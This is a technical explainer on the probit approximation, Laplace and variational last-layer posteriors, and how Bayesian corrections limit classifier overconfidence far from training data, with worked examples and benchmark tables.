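For v = 1, the recursion gives e(1) = 0.303, e(2) = 0.155, e(3) = 0.069 and e(4) = 0.0281. The exact confidence at a mean logit of 4 is therefore 0.9719, while the correction gives 0.9674. The table below compares the approximations at this logit. Its exact values for v = 10 and v = 100 come from numerical integration. "Φ only" leaves out the final step back to the sigmoid.

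| v | Exact | π/8 | Φ only | 3/π² | 0.368 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9820 | 0.9820 | 0.9939 | 0.9820 | 0.9820 |
| 1 | 0.9719 | 0.9674 | 0.9832 | 0.9708 | 0.9683 |
| 10 | 0.8649 | 0.8584 | 0.8706 | 0.8798 | 0.8640 |
| 100 | 0.6531 | 0.6526 | 0.6536 | 0.6713 | 0.6571 |

No single constant is right everywhere, so each of the three comes closest in one row. When v is small, expanding both the exact average and the formula shows that the constant should be tanh(m/2)/m, which is 0.5 near the decision boundary and 0.24 at a logit of 4. π/8 therefore shrinks logits below about 1.85 too little and larger ones too much. Holmes, Arps and Reale (2026), in *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution*, report a numerically integrated average of 0.6967 at m = 1 and v = 1. The correction gives 0.7000, which is slightly too confident. As v grows with m fixed, the correct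 constant approaches π/8.

Crooks puts the largest absolute error below 0.02. The errors come from the tails, because Φ approaches 0 and 1 much faster than the sigmoid. At a logit of 4, the sigmoid gives the other class a probability of 0.018, while the stretched Φ gives it 0.006. At a logit of 8, the sigmoid's probability for that class is over a thousand times larger than Φ's.

Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the final step back to the sigmoid is optional, since computers can evaluate Φ easily. They find that the step improves the approximation overall, possibly because it restores the sigmoid's thicker tails. It removes the error at v = 0 and more than halves it at v = 1. At v = 10, the approximations with and without the step are about equally far from the exact value, on opposite sides.

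When v is large, converting back to the sigmoid can make the approximation less accurate. The logit's Gaussian spread is then much larger than the logistic variable's, so the true average is already close to the Gaussian cumulative curve Φ. At m = 17.5 and v = 100, the exact average is 0.957. Stopping at Φ gives 0.958, and the full correction gives 0.940.

These errors are small compared with the effect of a wrong variance. At m = 4, doubling v from 10 to 20 lowers the corrected confidence from 0.858 to 0.793, a drop ten times as large as the approximation error at v = 10. A more accurate formula therefore helps little unless the estimate of v is already very good.

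Applications that depend on very small probabilities are an exception. When m equals v, the exact probability of the negative class is ½e^(−v/2). At m = v = 16 this is 0.00017, but the correction gives 0.0027, about 16 times as much. Someone using the output to estimate the rate of a rare failure would get the wrong order of magnitude, even though the absolute error is only 0.0025.

*Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2016) describes a more accurate method by Monahan and Stefanski, who replace the sigmoid with a weighted mixture of Gaussian curves instead of a single one. The identity above then gives each curve's exact average. The paper reports that this method, too, is generally more accurate near zero than away from it. In another more accurate method, Holmes and colleagues build the sigmoid from exponential functions, which also have known averages over a Gaussian.

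A Taylor expansion, the more obvious shortcut, works badly. It adds ½σ″(m)v to the sigmoid at the mean logit, where σ″ is the second derivative. At m = 4 and v = 10, this gives a reasonable 0.897. At v = 100, it gives 0.13, which reverses the predicted class. Daunizeau notes that the expansion can also produce probabilities above 1.

### Sampling instead of a formula

Monte Carlo sampling avoids replacing the sigmoid with a probit function. It draws S logits from N(m, v), applies the sigmoid to each and averages the results. The average is correct in expectation, and its typical error is the standard deviation of the sampled probabilities divided by √S.

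When the logit has mean m = 4 and variance v = 10, the sampled probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.24. Averaging 100 draws then gives a typical error of 0.024, nearly four times that of the probit correction, and matching the correction's accuracy takes about 1,350 draws. At v = 1 the sampled probabilities vary much less, and 50 draws are enough to match it. At v = 100 it would take several hundred thousand, because the correction happens to be very accurate there.

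For two classes and a Gaussian logit, numerical integration is more accurate than either method. Evaluating the sigmoid at 33 evenly spaced logits from −12 to 20, and weighting each value by the Gaussian density, reproduces the exact 0.8649 to four decimals. The formula is appealing because it is simple, shows directly how confidence depends on m and v, and always gives the same answer for the same input.

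Sampling needs neither a Gaussian posterior nor a logit that is linear in the weights, because it draws complete weight settings and runs the network with each. Every draw requires another run of the network, or at least of the layers with uncertain weights. With a limited number of draws, noise can also push a prediction near 0.5 to the wrong side.

### What the correction can and cannot change

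The divisor is always positive, so the corrected logit has the same sign as m. If the posterior is centred on the trained weights, m is the trained network's logit, and the correction changes neither the predicted class nor the accuracy. Kristiadi and colleagues prove this and contrast it with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages over runs with randomly disabled units and can move the decision boundary. A method that moves the posterior's centre can change m and therefore the predicted class.

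Decisions that use a threshold other than 0.5 can change. Suppose a clinic accepts an answer only if its confidence is at least 0.9, which corresponds to a logit of 2.2. After the correction, an answer passes only if

|m| ≥ 2.2 · √(1 + πv/8)

With v = 10, the mean logit has to be at least 4.9, so an answer with m = 4, which had a confidence of 0.982 before the correction, goes to a doctor.

The divisor is never below 1, so dividing by it lowers confidence, or leaves it unchanged if v or m is zero. The exact average behaves the same way because the sigmoid flattens out, so when m is positive, logits above m raise the average less than logits equally far below m lower it. Confidence never drops below 0.5, however large v becomes.

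If v were the same for every input, the correction would be temperature scaling with T = √(1 + πv/8). A variance of 10, for example, would give a temperature of 2.22. In practice v differs between inputs, so the correction can change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence, which a single temperature cannot do.

Ting describes a classifier that was trained mostly on typical spiral and elliptical galaxies and can classify a peculiar galaxy unlike any of them with 99% confidence. Suppose the logit variance v is 10 for the peculiar galaxy, and that a typical spiral has a confidence of 95.3% and a variance of 0.5. The correction lowers the confidence to 88.8% for the peculiar galaxy and 94.0% for the spiral. An astronomer who checks the least certain classifications first would now check the peculiar galaxy before the spiral. Any gain in AUROC must come from reorderings like this, which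 help only if v is larger for the inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

A low corrected probability can come from uncertain weights or from an ambiguous input. A mean logit of 4 with a variance of 100 gives 0.653, and so does a mean logit of 0.63 with no variance. More training data could reduce the variance in the first case, but the second has no weight uncertainty to reduce because the input itself is ambiguous.

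The variance of the probability across weight settings separates the two cases. Write p = σ(a) for the probability under one weight setting, q for its average and D for the divisor. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p) = p − p², so the average of p² is q minus the average slope. Holmes and colleagues use the fact that the average slope equals the rate at which q changes with m. For the probit correction this rate is q(1 − q)/D, which gives

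Var(p) ≈ q(1 − q)(1 − 1/D)

Daunizeau derived the same expression by matching moments, using his own constant in D. The factor q(1 − q) is the total variance of a label that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so 1 − 1/D is the share of that variance due to uncertain weights. This share is 84% for the input with m = 4 and v = 100, and zero for the ambiguous input.

This second formula is less reliable than the first. At m = 4 and v = 10, it gives a standard deviation of 0.26 for p, close to the exact 0.24, but at m = 4 and v = 1 it gives 0.069, more than twice the exact 0.032.

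Because the correction only lowers confidence, it makes an underconfident classifier more underconfident. Suppose a classifier is right on 85% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.75. If those inputs have a logit variance of 2, the correction lowers the confidence to 0.69 and widens the gap from 10 points to 16. Temperature scaling could close the gap with a temperature below 1, but the correction always divides the logit by at least 1, whatever the variance.

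A classifier that starts out well calibrated can become underconfident in the same way. Kristiadi and colleagues show that widening the prior over the weights steadily lowers the corrected confidence when Σ comes from a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian fitted around the trained weights. They warn against making the prior as wide as possible to curb overconfidence far from the training data, because this also lowers confidence on inputs near that data, where high confidence may have been justified.

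## Where the weight covariance comes from

The probit correction needs the weight covariance Σ, which ordinary training does not produce. The Laplace approximation estimates it after training by fitting a Gaussian to the posterior around the trained weights. This requires no retraining, so it works even on a network trained by someone else.

### The Laplace approximation step by step

Training with weight decay minimises

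L(w) = −Σ_n log p(y_n | x_n, w) + ‖w‖² / (2τ²)

The first term is the total NLL on the training set. The second is the weight decay penalty. Up to a constant, it equals minus the log of a Gaussian prior that gives every weight mean 0 and variance τ². So e^(−L(w)) is proportional to the posterior, and the trained weights w* sit at its peak. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, set out the rest of the procedure:

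1. Compute H, the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of the total NLL at w*.
2. Add the prior precision, 1/τ², to each diagonal entry.
3. Invert the result: Σ = (H + I/τ²)⁻¹.
4. For an input with last-layer features h, read off v = hᵀΣh.

This works because the gradient of L is zero at w*, so close to w* the loss is approximately a quadratic bowl:

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ(H + I/τ²)(w − w*)

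Exponentiating the negative of this quadratic gives a Gaussian with covariance Σ. The variance is small in directions where the quadratic curves steeply, because a small change in the weights there makes the fit to the data much worse. In flat directions, only the prior limits the variance. The method uses the shape of the loss at a single point, so it misses any skew in the posterior and any other good weight settings further away.

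### A worked example with two features

In logistic regression, each training example adds p(1 − p)hhᵀ to H, where p is the predicted probability. Suppose there are two features, one common and one rare, and 404 training examples. In 400 of them, the common feature is 1 and the rare one is 0, and 352 of these (88%) are positive. In the other four, the common feature is 0 and the rare one is 0.1, and all four are positive.

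With a prior variance of 10, training gives the common feature a weight of 1.99 and the rare one a weight of 1.82. The curvature for each weight is

common: 400 × 0.8795 × 0.1205 = 42.4

rare: 4 × 0.1² × 0.545 × 0.455 = 0.0099

No example contains both features, so the off-diagonal entries of H are zero. Adding the prior precision of 0.1 and inverting gives a variance of 0.024 for the common weight and 9.1 for the rare one, close to its prior variance of 10.

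Suppose one new input has only the common feature at 1 and another has only the rare feature at 1. The trained classifier's confidence is similar for both, at 0.88 and 0.86. The correction leaves the first confidence at 0.88 and lowers the second to 0.70.

More data would shrink v further for the common feature. The next table keeps the share of positive examples at 88% and varies the number of examples.

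| Examples with the common feature | v | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.347 | 0.872 | 0.858 |
| 100 | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.874 |
| 400 | 0.024 | 0.880 | 0.879 |

The curvature grows in proportion to the number of examples while the prior precision stays at 0.1, so v falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples and the correction disappears. The rare feature needs far more examples for the same effect because each example adds curvature in proportion to the square of the feature's value. Bringing its v down to 1 would take about 360 examples in which the feature equals 0.1.

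The variance v also depends on the labels. If all 400 examples with the common feature had been positive, its weight would have grown to 6.4 and the predicted probability to 0.998. Because p(1 − p) is tiny at that probability, the curvature would be only 0.64 and v would be 1.35, almost 60 times as large as before. With 10,000 examples, all positive, v would still be 0.97. Some of the correction therefore remains even with plenty of data when a classifier fits its training labels with near-certainty, although with 400 examples it lowers the confidence only from 0.998 to 0.995.

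### Curvature in a deep network

For a deep network, let d again be the gradient of the logit z with respect to the weights, and ∇²z the matrix of its second derivatives. An example with label y (1 or 0) then contributes two terms to H:

p(1 − p) ddᵀ + (p − y) ∇²z

The second term can make the curvature negative in some directions, and H + I/τ² may then have no inverse that is a valid covariance. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) keeps only the first term:

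G = Σ_n p_n(1 − p_n) d_n d_nᵀ

The Gauss-Newton approximation to the Hessian never has negative curvature, so adding the prior precision and inverting always gives a valid covariance. The term it leaves out is small when the predictions are close to the labels. That term is exactly zero if only the last layer's weights are uncertain, because the logit is linear in those weights.

Leaving out ∇²z amounts to making the same first-order expansion that gave v = dᵀΣd, which treats the network as linear in its weights around w*:

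z(x, w) ≈ z(x, w*) + dᵀ(w − w*)

With several logits, the gradients form the columns of the Jacobian J, and the logits have covariance JᵀΣJ. The linearised network can still be a complicated function of the input, because the gradient d changes with the input.

### Shortcuts and their costs

A network with a million weights has a covariance matrix with 10¹² entries, which take up four terabytes at four bytes each. The computation needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of weights. Practical versions of the method therefore simplify the matrix or restrict it to part of the network.

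The simplification that needs the least storage keeps only the diagonal of G, which has one number per weight. It can give a very inaccurate variance when features occur together. Suppose that 40 training examples all have two features equal to 1, that the predicted probability is 0.5 for each, and that the prior variance is 10. The data then determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. For an input where one feature is 1 and the other is −1, the full covariance gives v = 20, while the diagonal version gives 0.2, as if the data had determined each weight separately.

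Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) keeps correlations within each layer but ignores those between layers. It approximates a layer's block of G by the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. A Kronecker product multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its full block has 69 billion entries, while the two factors have 524,288 between them. Inverting the product requires inverting only the two factors.

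KFAC assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. After the prior precision is added, the result is no longer a Kronecker product. A common workaround adds the square root of the prior precision, 1/τ, to the diagonal of each factor. Multiplying out the factors then gives extra positive terms in the precision, which make v too small. Daxberger and colleagues describe an exact alternative that uses the eigenvectors of the factors.

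A last-layer method keeps all the earlier weights fixed. With two classes and 512 features, the full covariance matrix has 262,144 entries and needs no further approximation. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, it would have about four trillion, so large last layers need KFAC as well.

Kristiadi and colleagues timed these versions on an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Times are in seconds, and prediction times are for the whole test set.

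| Method | Fitting the covariance | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | – | 1.2 |
| Last layer | 23.0 | 1.7 |
| Diagonal, all layers | 22.9 | 100.0 |
| KFAC, all layers | 78.1 | 151.0 |

The all-layer methods were slow at prediction mainly because they ran the network once for each of 20 sampled weight settings. The last-layer method also drew samples, but it could reuse the features from a single run.

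A last-layer method treats the features as certain, so an unfamiliar image gets the same v as a familiar one if the earlier layers map both to the same features. Even so, when Daxberger and colleagues fitted Laplace approximations to trained image classifiers, the last-layer version typically did better than the all-layer one. They recommend it as the default, with KFAC for the covariance and the probit approximation for predictions.

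### What the prior variance does

The prior variance τ² used to compute Σ need not match the weight decay used in training, which may be unknown for a downloaded network. Practitioners often tune τ² after training, without changing the weights.

| Prior variance | v, rare feature at 1 | Confidence, rare feature | Confidence, common feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
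| 100 | 50.2 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The prior variance matters a lot for the rare feature and hardly at all for the common one. The two cases are less distinct in a real network, because ordinary inputs usually have some component along directions that the training data barely cover.

**Marginal likelihood.** One way to choose τ² is to maximise the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. The Laplace approximation gives its logarithm as

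log p(data | w*) − ‖w*‖² / (2τ²) − ½ log det(I + τ²H)

The first term doesn't depend on τ² if the weights stay fixed. The second is higher when the prior is wide enough to make the trained weights plausible, and the third is lower when the prior spreads its probability over many settings the data rule out. At the maximum, τ² equals the sum of the squared weights divided by the effective number of weights that the data determine. In the example, the sum is 7.26 and the effective number is 1.06, nearly all of it from the common feature, so τ² is 6.8 and the confidence for the rare feature is 0.73.

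This method needs no validation data, but it relies on the Gaussian approximation and a reasonable prior. With one variance for all weights, it also assumes that the weights the data don't determine have the same typical size as those they do. The four examples with the rare feature can't properly test that assumption.

Daxberger and colleagues also describe an online version that updates τ² during training. They found it reliable only when it covered all the weights.

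**Validation likelihood.** One can also choose the τ² whose corrected predictions have the lowest NLL on held-out labelled examples. This measures the quality of the predictions directly, but it assumes that the classifier will later meet similar inputs. In the example, a validation set like the training set would contain the rare feature in only about one input in a hundred. The feature's value in those inputs would be 0.1, so v would be at most 0.5 for any prior variance in the table. The validation NLL would therefore barely differ between these prior variances, even though the confidence for a rare feature at 1 ranges from 0.60 to 0.82. Kristiadi and colleagues reject this criterion for controlling confidence far from the training data, because it uses only inputs close to that data.

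**Validation with unfamiliar inputs.** Kristiadi and colleagues instead add a second set of inputs on which the classifier should be uncertain. They choose τ² to maximise

mean log p(true class), on familiar inputs + λ · mean entropy, on unfamiliar inputs

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally probable. The experiments used λ = 0.25 and random noise as the unfamiliar inputs. The method assumes that these inputs resemble the ones the classifier will encounter, and the choice of λ reflects a preference about how to weigh the two goals. In the two-class case, raising τ² always increases the entropy, so only the familiar inputs limit it. If predictions on the familiar inputs hardly changed with τ², as in the example, the criterion would favor the largest possible prior variance.

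### Why sampled weights can ruin predictions

Monte Carlo sampling from the Laplace posterior runs the original network, so it needs no linearisation. Sampling is sound for a last-layer method because the logit is linear in the uncertain weights. When all layers are uncertain, the resulting classifier can fail even on its training data.

Suppose a network with a single ReLU unit has the logit w₂·max(0, w₁x), and training on many examples with x = 1 gives w₁ = w₂ = 2. For x = 1, the logit is then 4 and the confidence is 0.98. Any other positive weights whose product is 4, such as 8 and 0.5, give the same logit, so these equivalent settings lie on a curve.

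At the trained weights, the curve runs in the direction that raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by the same amount t. The GGN has zero curvature in that direction, so the Laplace approximation gives it the full prior variance. This does no harm in the linearised network, where the logit stays at 4 for every t. But a straight line in that direction leaves the curve, and the logit in the original network is (2 − t)·max(0, 2 + t). At t = 3 the logit is −5, and the network confidently predicts the wrong class. At t = −3 the ReLU unit is off and the logit is 0.

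With a prior variance of 10, about 19% of samples reverse the prediction and another 19% switch the unit off. Averaging over the samples lowers the classifier's probability for this input from a well-supported 0.98 to about 0.68. The linearised network keeps it at 0.98 because the many training examples make v very small there.

Large networks have many such directions, since they have far more weights than the training data can determine. Daxberger and colleagues cite Alexander Immer and colleagues, who attribute the failure to a mismatch between the GGN, which describes the curvature of the linearised network, and the predictions, which come from the original network. Linearising the predictions removes the mismatch.

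In 2024, Hrittik Roy, Marco Miani and colleagues proposed a different repair, Laplace diffusion, which keeps the original network and changes how its weights are sampled. Starting from the trained weights, the method takes many small random steps and recomputes the curvature at each one. In the single-unit network, the steps would bend along the curve of equivalent settings instead of leaving it in a straight line. The drawback is the extra computation needed at every step. The table gives test accuracy for three ten-class image datasets.

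| Trained on | Laplace, linearised | Laplace, original network | Laplace diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.6% | 14.6% | 98.7% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 86.2% | 9.8% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.3% | 71.7% | 90.5% |

On two of the datasets, sampling from the ordinary Laplace posterior reduced the network's accuracy almost to chance. NLL followed the same pattern, and on CIFAR-10 it was 0.61 for the linearised network, 1.00 for ordinary sampling and 0.35 for diffusion. For separating CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, the AUROCs were 85%, 60% and 86% in the same order, so diffusion had almost no advantage over linearising on this task.

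The ECE values published with these results are harder to use, because at least one of them can't be standard ECE. Standard ECE can't exceed the error rate plus one minus the mean confidence, which is 0.025 for diffusion on MNIST, but the published value is 0.137. The accuracy and NLL figures support the explanation of why sampling fails, but they don't show how well calibrated the repaired predictions are.

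In 2025, Miani, Roy and Hauberg kept the linearised network and gave the weights variance only in directions that leave every training prediction unchanged. An input then gets a large v only if its gradient d points partly outside the space spanned by the training gradients. Finding that part exactly would require inverting a huge matrix, so their algorithm works through the training data in batches and repeats this until the result converges. Each pass takes about as much computation as an epoch of training.

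On four image datasets, this method's accuracy, mean confidence and NLL were all within 0.001 of the trained network's. It therefore avoids the damage that sampling can do, but it also doesn't reduce any overconfidence on ordinary test images. In principle, it also treats a direction as certain after too few examples. In the two-feature example, it would set v to zero even for the rare feature, because its derivation assumes the training labels have no noise, so four examples are enough to fix the weight.

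In 2024, Miani, Lorenzo Beretta and Hauberg published a related score that requires storing a compressed summary of the main training gradients. With the same memory budget, it separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers better than a low-rank linearised Laplace approximation (AUROC 76% against 67%). But it scored 26% at separating handwritten digits from clothing, far worse than random ranking, while a diagonal Laplace approximation scored 94%. So accounting for the weight directions that leave predictions unchanged does not by itself guarantee a useful v.

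### Variational last layers

The main alternative to a last-layer Laplace approximation is the variational Bayesian last layer (VBLL), which James Harrison, John Willes and Jasper Snoek introduced in 2024. Instead of reading the covariance off the curvature after training, VBLL learns it. It represents the last layer's weights by a Gaussian q and adjusts the mean and covariance of q to maximise a lower bound on

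E_q[log p(data | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is the average log-likelihood over weights drawn from q, which is higher when those weights fit the data better. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. It keeps the variance from collapsing where the data provide little information.

The best Gaussian under this objective has a precision equal to the prior precision plus the curvature averaged over q, whereas the Laplace approximation uses only the curvature at the peak. The difference matters when the posterior is skewed, as when all 400 examples with the common feature are positive. Weights above the peak then still fit the data well, but the fit soon worsens below it. The variational Gaussian therefore shifts towards larger weights, with a mean of 7.0 and a variance of 1.25, compared with 6.4 and 1.35 for the Laplace approximation.

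Computing the average log-likelihood exactly would require sampling or numerical integration, so VBLL uses a bound with a simple formula. For a positive example and a single logit with mean m and variance v, the same argument gives

E[−log σ(a)] ≤ log(1 + e^(−m + v/2))

The bound is close when v is small but loosens as v grows. At m = 4 and v = 10 it gives 1.31, while the true average is 0.25. Training on the bound therefore penalises large variances more than the exact objective would, which can leave v too small.

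VBLL can train the earlier layers at the same time, so the features can adapt to the uncertainty in the last layer. It can also run on fixed features from a trained network. Storing a full covariance for each class takes memory that grows with the square of the number of features. As with Laplace, the user still has to choose the prior variance. Because VBLL learns the mean as well as the covariance, it can change the predicted class.

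## What the correction does far from the training data

As an input moves away from the training data, the logit variance of a ReLU network grows, and so does the divisor in the probit correction. Hein and colleagues proved that without the correction, confidence tends to 1. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that with two classes and a Gaussian over the weights, the corrected confidence levels off below 1. The level depends on the covariance and can be anywhere from barely above 0.5 to almost 1.

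### Why confidence levels off

Take a last-layer method and scale an input x by a growing factor δ. Once the ray has entered its last region, the last-layer features are h = δg + c, where g and c are fixed vectors. For large δ, the mean logit is about δμᵀg and the variance is about δ²gᵀΣg. The standard deviation therefore grows in proportion to δ, just as the mean does, and the corrected logit tends to

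|μᵀg| / √(π/8 · gᵀΣg)

Different weight settings make the logit grow at different rates along the ray. Let r be the absolute value of the mean rate divided by the standard deviation of the rate. The limiting confidence is then σ(√(8/π) r), or about σ(1.6r).

Suppose the mean logit is 2δ, as in the small two-unit network. The table gives the confidence with and without the correction for two variances.

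| δ | Uncorrected | v = δ² | v = 25δ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.845 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.924 | 0.653 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.954 | 0.654 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.654 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.961 | 0.654 |

With v = δ², the classifier is 96% confident about inputs far from its training data. With v = 25δ², its confidence about those inputs drops to 65%, but it is also only 65% confident at δ = 1, where the training data might be.

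Very far from the training data, almost every weight setting gives one class a probability near 1. The exact average of their predictions therefore tends to Φ(r), the share of weight settings that favor the predicted class. This share is 0.977 for v = δ² and 0.655 for v = 25δ², close to the limits in the table. Ulmer and Cinà saw something similar in plots for small sets of networks, where the level at which uncertainty settled appeared to depend on how much the networks disagreed.

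### The two theorems

For a last-layer Gaussian, Kristiadi and colleagues proved that for any input x, the limiting confidence is at most

σ(‖μ‖ / √(π/8 · λmin(Σ)))

Here ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean weight vector, and λmin(Σ) is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance, which is the variance in the direction where the weights are most certain. In the proof, the numerator |μᵀg| is at most ‖μ‖‖g‖, and the term gᵀΣg in the denominator is at least λmin(Σ)‖g‖², so the length of g cancels.

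This bound covers every direction at once, so it can be extremely loose. In the earlier example with a common and a rare feature, the mean weights were 1.99 and 1.82 and the variances 0.024 and 9.1, so the bound is less than a trillionth below 1. If only the rare feature grows, the confidence tends to 0.72, which is reasonable, but if only the common feature grows, it tends to about a billionth below 1.

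The common feature's weight is well determined because 400 training examples contain the feature, but its value is 1 in all of them, so they provide no information about what happens when it is 1,000. The correction accounts for uncertainty about the slope of the line but assumes that the line continues. Adding examples shrinks the variance and moves the limiting confidence closer to 1, even if none of the new examples is further out.

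When all the weights are uncertain, let the logit in the last region be uᵀx plus a constant, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of u with respect to the weights. The limiting confidence is at most

σ(‖u‖ / (s_min(J) · √(π/8 · λmin(Σ))))

where s_min(J) is the smallest singular value of J. It is small if some change in the input direction makes the logit's growth rate almost insensitive to the weights, and if it is zero there is no useful bound. This theorem uses the linearised network and requires at least as many weights as input features.

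The correction puts a ceiling on confidence, but neither theorem implies that confidence falls with distance. For networks without biases, Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the corrected confidence approaches its limit from below once the ray is in its last region, as in the table, so confidence can still rise with distance.

If the model includes biases, confidence can fall as δ grows. Suppose the mean logit is still 2δ, but errors in the slope and the constant term nearly cancel at δ = 1, so that v is close to 25(δ − 1)². The confidence is then 0.88 at δ = 1, 0.77 at δ = 2 and 0.69 at δ = 5, and it tends to the same 0.65 as before. The uncertainty in the logit resembles the error band around a fitted line, which is narrowest where the data are. Lower confidence far from the data is desirable, but it depends on a covariance that reflects where the training data lie.

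Confidence far from the training data has a ceiling below 1 for any Gaussian over the weights with some variance in every direction, whether or not that Gaussian approximates the posterior. The ceiling is therefore not evidence that the covariance is right. Kristiadi and colleagues tried a Gaussian that ignored the training data and had equal variance in all directions. Confidence far from the data still settled below 1, but predictions near the data lost their structure.

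### Tests on scaled noise

To test the two-class result, Kristiadi and colleagues took the two classes that a ten-class or hundred-class network confused most often and trained a classifier on those alone. They then generated 2,000 images of uniform random noise and multiplied every pixel by 100. The table gives mean confidence and the AUROC for separating real images from noise, both in per cent and averaged over ten trials, first for the trained network and then for the last-layer correction.

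| Two classes from | Confidence, real images | Confidence, scaled noise | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9 / 79.4 | 100.0 / 67.5 | 0.2 / 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 / 76.4 | 98.9 / 50.6 | 11.3 / 99.5 |
| SVHN | 99.4 / 80.7 | 98.8 / 51.2 | 50.5 / 99.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5 / 66.7 | 100.0 / 53.5 | 1.5 / 93.6 |

On three of the four datasets, the correction brought confidence on the noise to within four percentage points of the 50% minimum. The uncorrected networks were usually more confident about noise than about real images, so their AUROC for telling the two apart was mostly far below 50%. Temperature scaling did not help, leaving confidence on the CIFAR-10 noise at 97.6%.

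The correction also lowered confidence on real images, by 19 to 28 percentage points. On the two MNIST classes, confidence fell from 99.9% to 79.4%, although the predicted classes stayed the same. Networks of this type classify more than 99% of MNIST digits correctly even with all ten classes, so the corrected classifier was almost certainly underconfident by a wide margin. Anyone who sent images with confidence below 0.9 to a human would have sent many easy digits.

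Part of this drawback comes from the prior variance, which Kristiadi and colleagues tuned partly to raise entropy on random noise. They then tested on the same kind of noise, multiplied by 100. The results show that a covariance tuned this way can control confidence on distant noise, but not how well a covariance chosen without noise would have done.

The theorems do not apply to more than two classes, so Kristiadi and colleagues tested whether the effect still occurs there. They multiplied the noise by 2,000 and averaged predictions over 100 samples of the weights for the last-layer method and 20 for the all-layer methods. Each cell gives the mean confidence, in per cent, on real images and then on the scaled noise.

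| Trained on | Uncorrected | Last layer | Diagonal, all layers | KFAC, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 / 100.0 | 98.4 / 99.9 | 84.5 / 84.9 | 92.9 / 55.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1 / 98.7 | 92.8 / 17.4 | 88.4 / 60.7 | 86.5 / 61.8 |
| SVHN | 98.5 / 98.7 | 93.2 / 27.5 | 88.8 / 60.8 | 90.8 / 62.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2 / 99.5 | 74.6 / 5.9 | 76.4 / 41.5 | 73.4 / 37.1 |

The last-layer method did best on three datasets but failed on MNIST, where its confidence on the noise was 99.9%. Its AUROC there was 9.6%, compared with 97.3% for KFAC, so one can't assume that the method works on a given network without checking. Kristiadi and colleagues suspect that the architecture or the training procedure made the eigenvalues of the covariance too small. In the two-class formula, a limit of 99.9% corresponds to r = 4.3, so the ceiling is useless even when the growth rate is uncertain by about a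 quarter of its size.

Sampling also limits how low these figures can go. At a scale of 2,000, nearly every sampled network puts almost all its probability on one class. If 100 samples each picked one of ten classes at random, the most frequently picked class would get about 15 picks on average, not 10. So 17.4% on CIFAR-10 is close to the lowest value to expect from 100 samples.

### Why finitely many units are not enough

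The ceiling exists because the mean and the standard deviation of the logit grow at the same rate. If the standard deviation grew faster, the corrected logit would tend to zero. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) traces the problem to the finite number of ReLU units and works out the effect of adding infinitely many more.

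If a network has a single input x and units of the form max(0, x − c), each with its kink at a different c and an independent random weight with variance 1, the variance of the output is the sum of (x − c)² over the units that are on. With ten units, at c = 0, 1, …, 9, every unit is on once x passes 9. The variance then grows roughly like 10x², and doubling x from 100 to 200 multiplies it by 4.2.

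Now put a unit at every whole number, without end. As x increases, more and more units switch on. About x units are on, and each contributes something of the order of x², so the variance grows like x³. Doubling x from 100 to 200 now multiplies it by 7.9. If the units are packed ever more densely while the variance of each weight shrinks to match, the sum becomes an integral:

∫₀ˣ s(x − c)² dc = sx³/3

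where s sets the overall scale.

The limit is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Kristiadi and colleagues add a mirror image for negative x, so the variance becomes s|x|³/3. For an input with N features, they average this over the features:

k(x) = (s / 3N) · Σ_i |x_i|³

A sum works better here than a product, because a product would be zero whenever a single feature was zero.

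The method adds the random function to the network's logit. The function has mean zero, so the mean logit stays the same, and the logit variance becomes v(x) + k(x). If the training inputs are centred and scaled to lie near the origin, k is tiny there. With s = 1, k is 0.0003 at a feature value of 0.1 and 333 at a value of 10. The training data would therefore barely change the added function's distribution, so one can use the function without training its infinitely many units or computing its posterior.

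With several classes, each logit gets an independent random function of this kind. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that, along every ray, each class probability then tends to 1/C, where C is the number of classes. The proof assumes a linearised network and a version of the probit correction for several logits. In the two-class proof, the mean logit grows like δ and the divisor like δ^1.5, so the corrected logit shrinks like 1/√δ.

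In the worked case, a mean logit of 2δ and a variance of δ³ give these confidences:

| δ | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.845 | 0.877 | 0.804 | 0.733 | 0.579 | 0.525 |

Confidence still rises a little at first, and the later fall is slow. Getting down to 0.55 takes a δ of about 250.

The theorem holds for any positive coefficient on the cubic term, but confidence falls much more slowly if the coefficient is small enough to barely affect predictions on familiar inputs. Suppose the network's own variance is δ² and the added variance is 0.01δ³. At δ = 1, the added variance makes no practical difference. At δ = 10, the confidence is 0.953, compared with 0.959 without it, and at δ = 100 it is still 0.905. It reaches 0.579 only at δ = 10,000.

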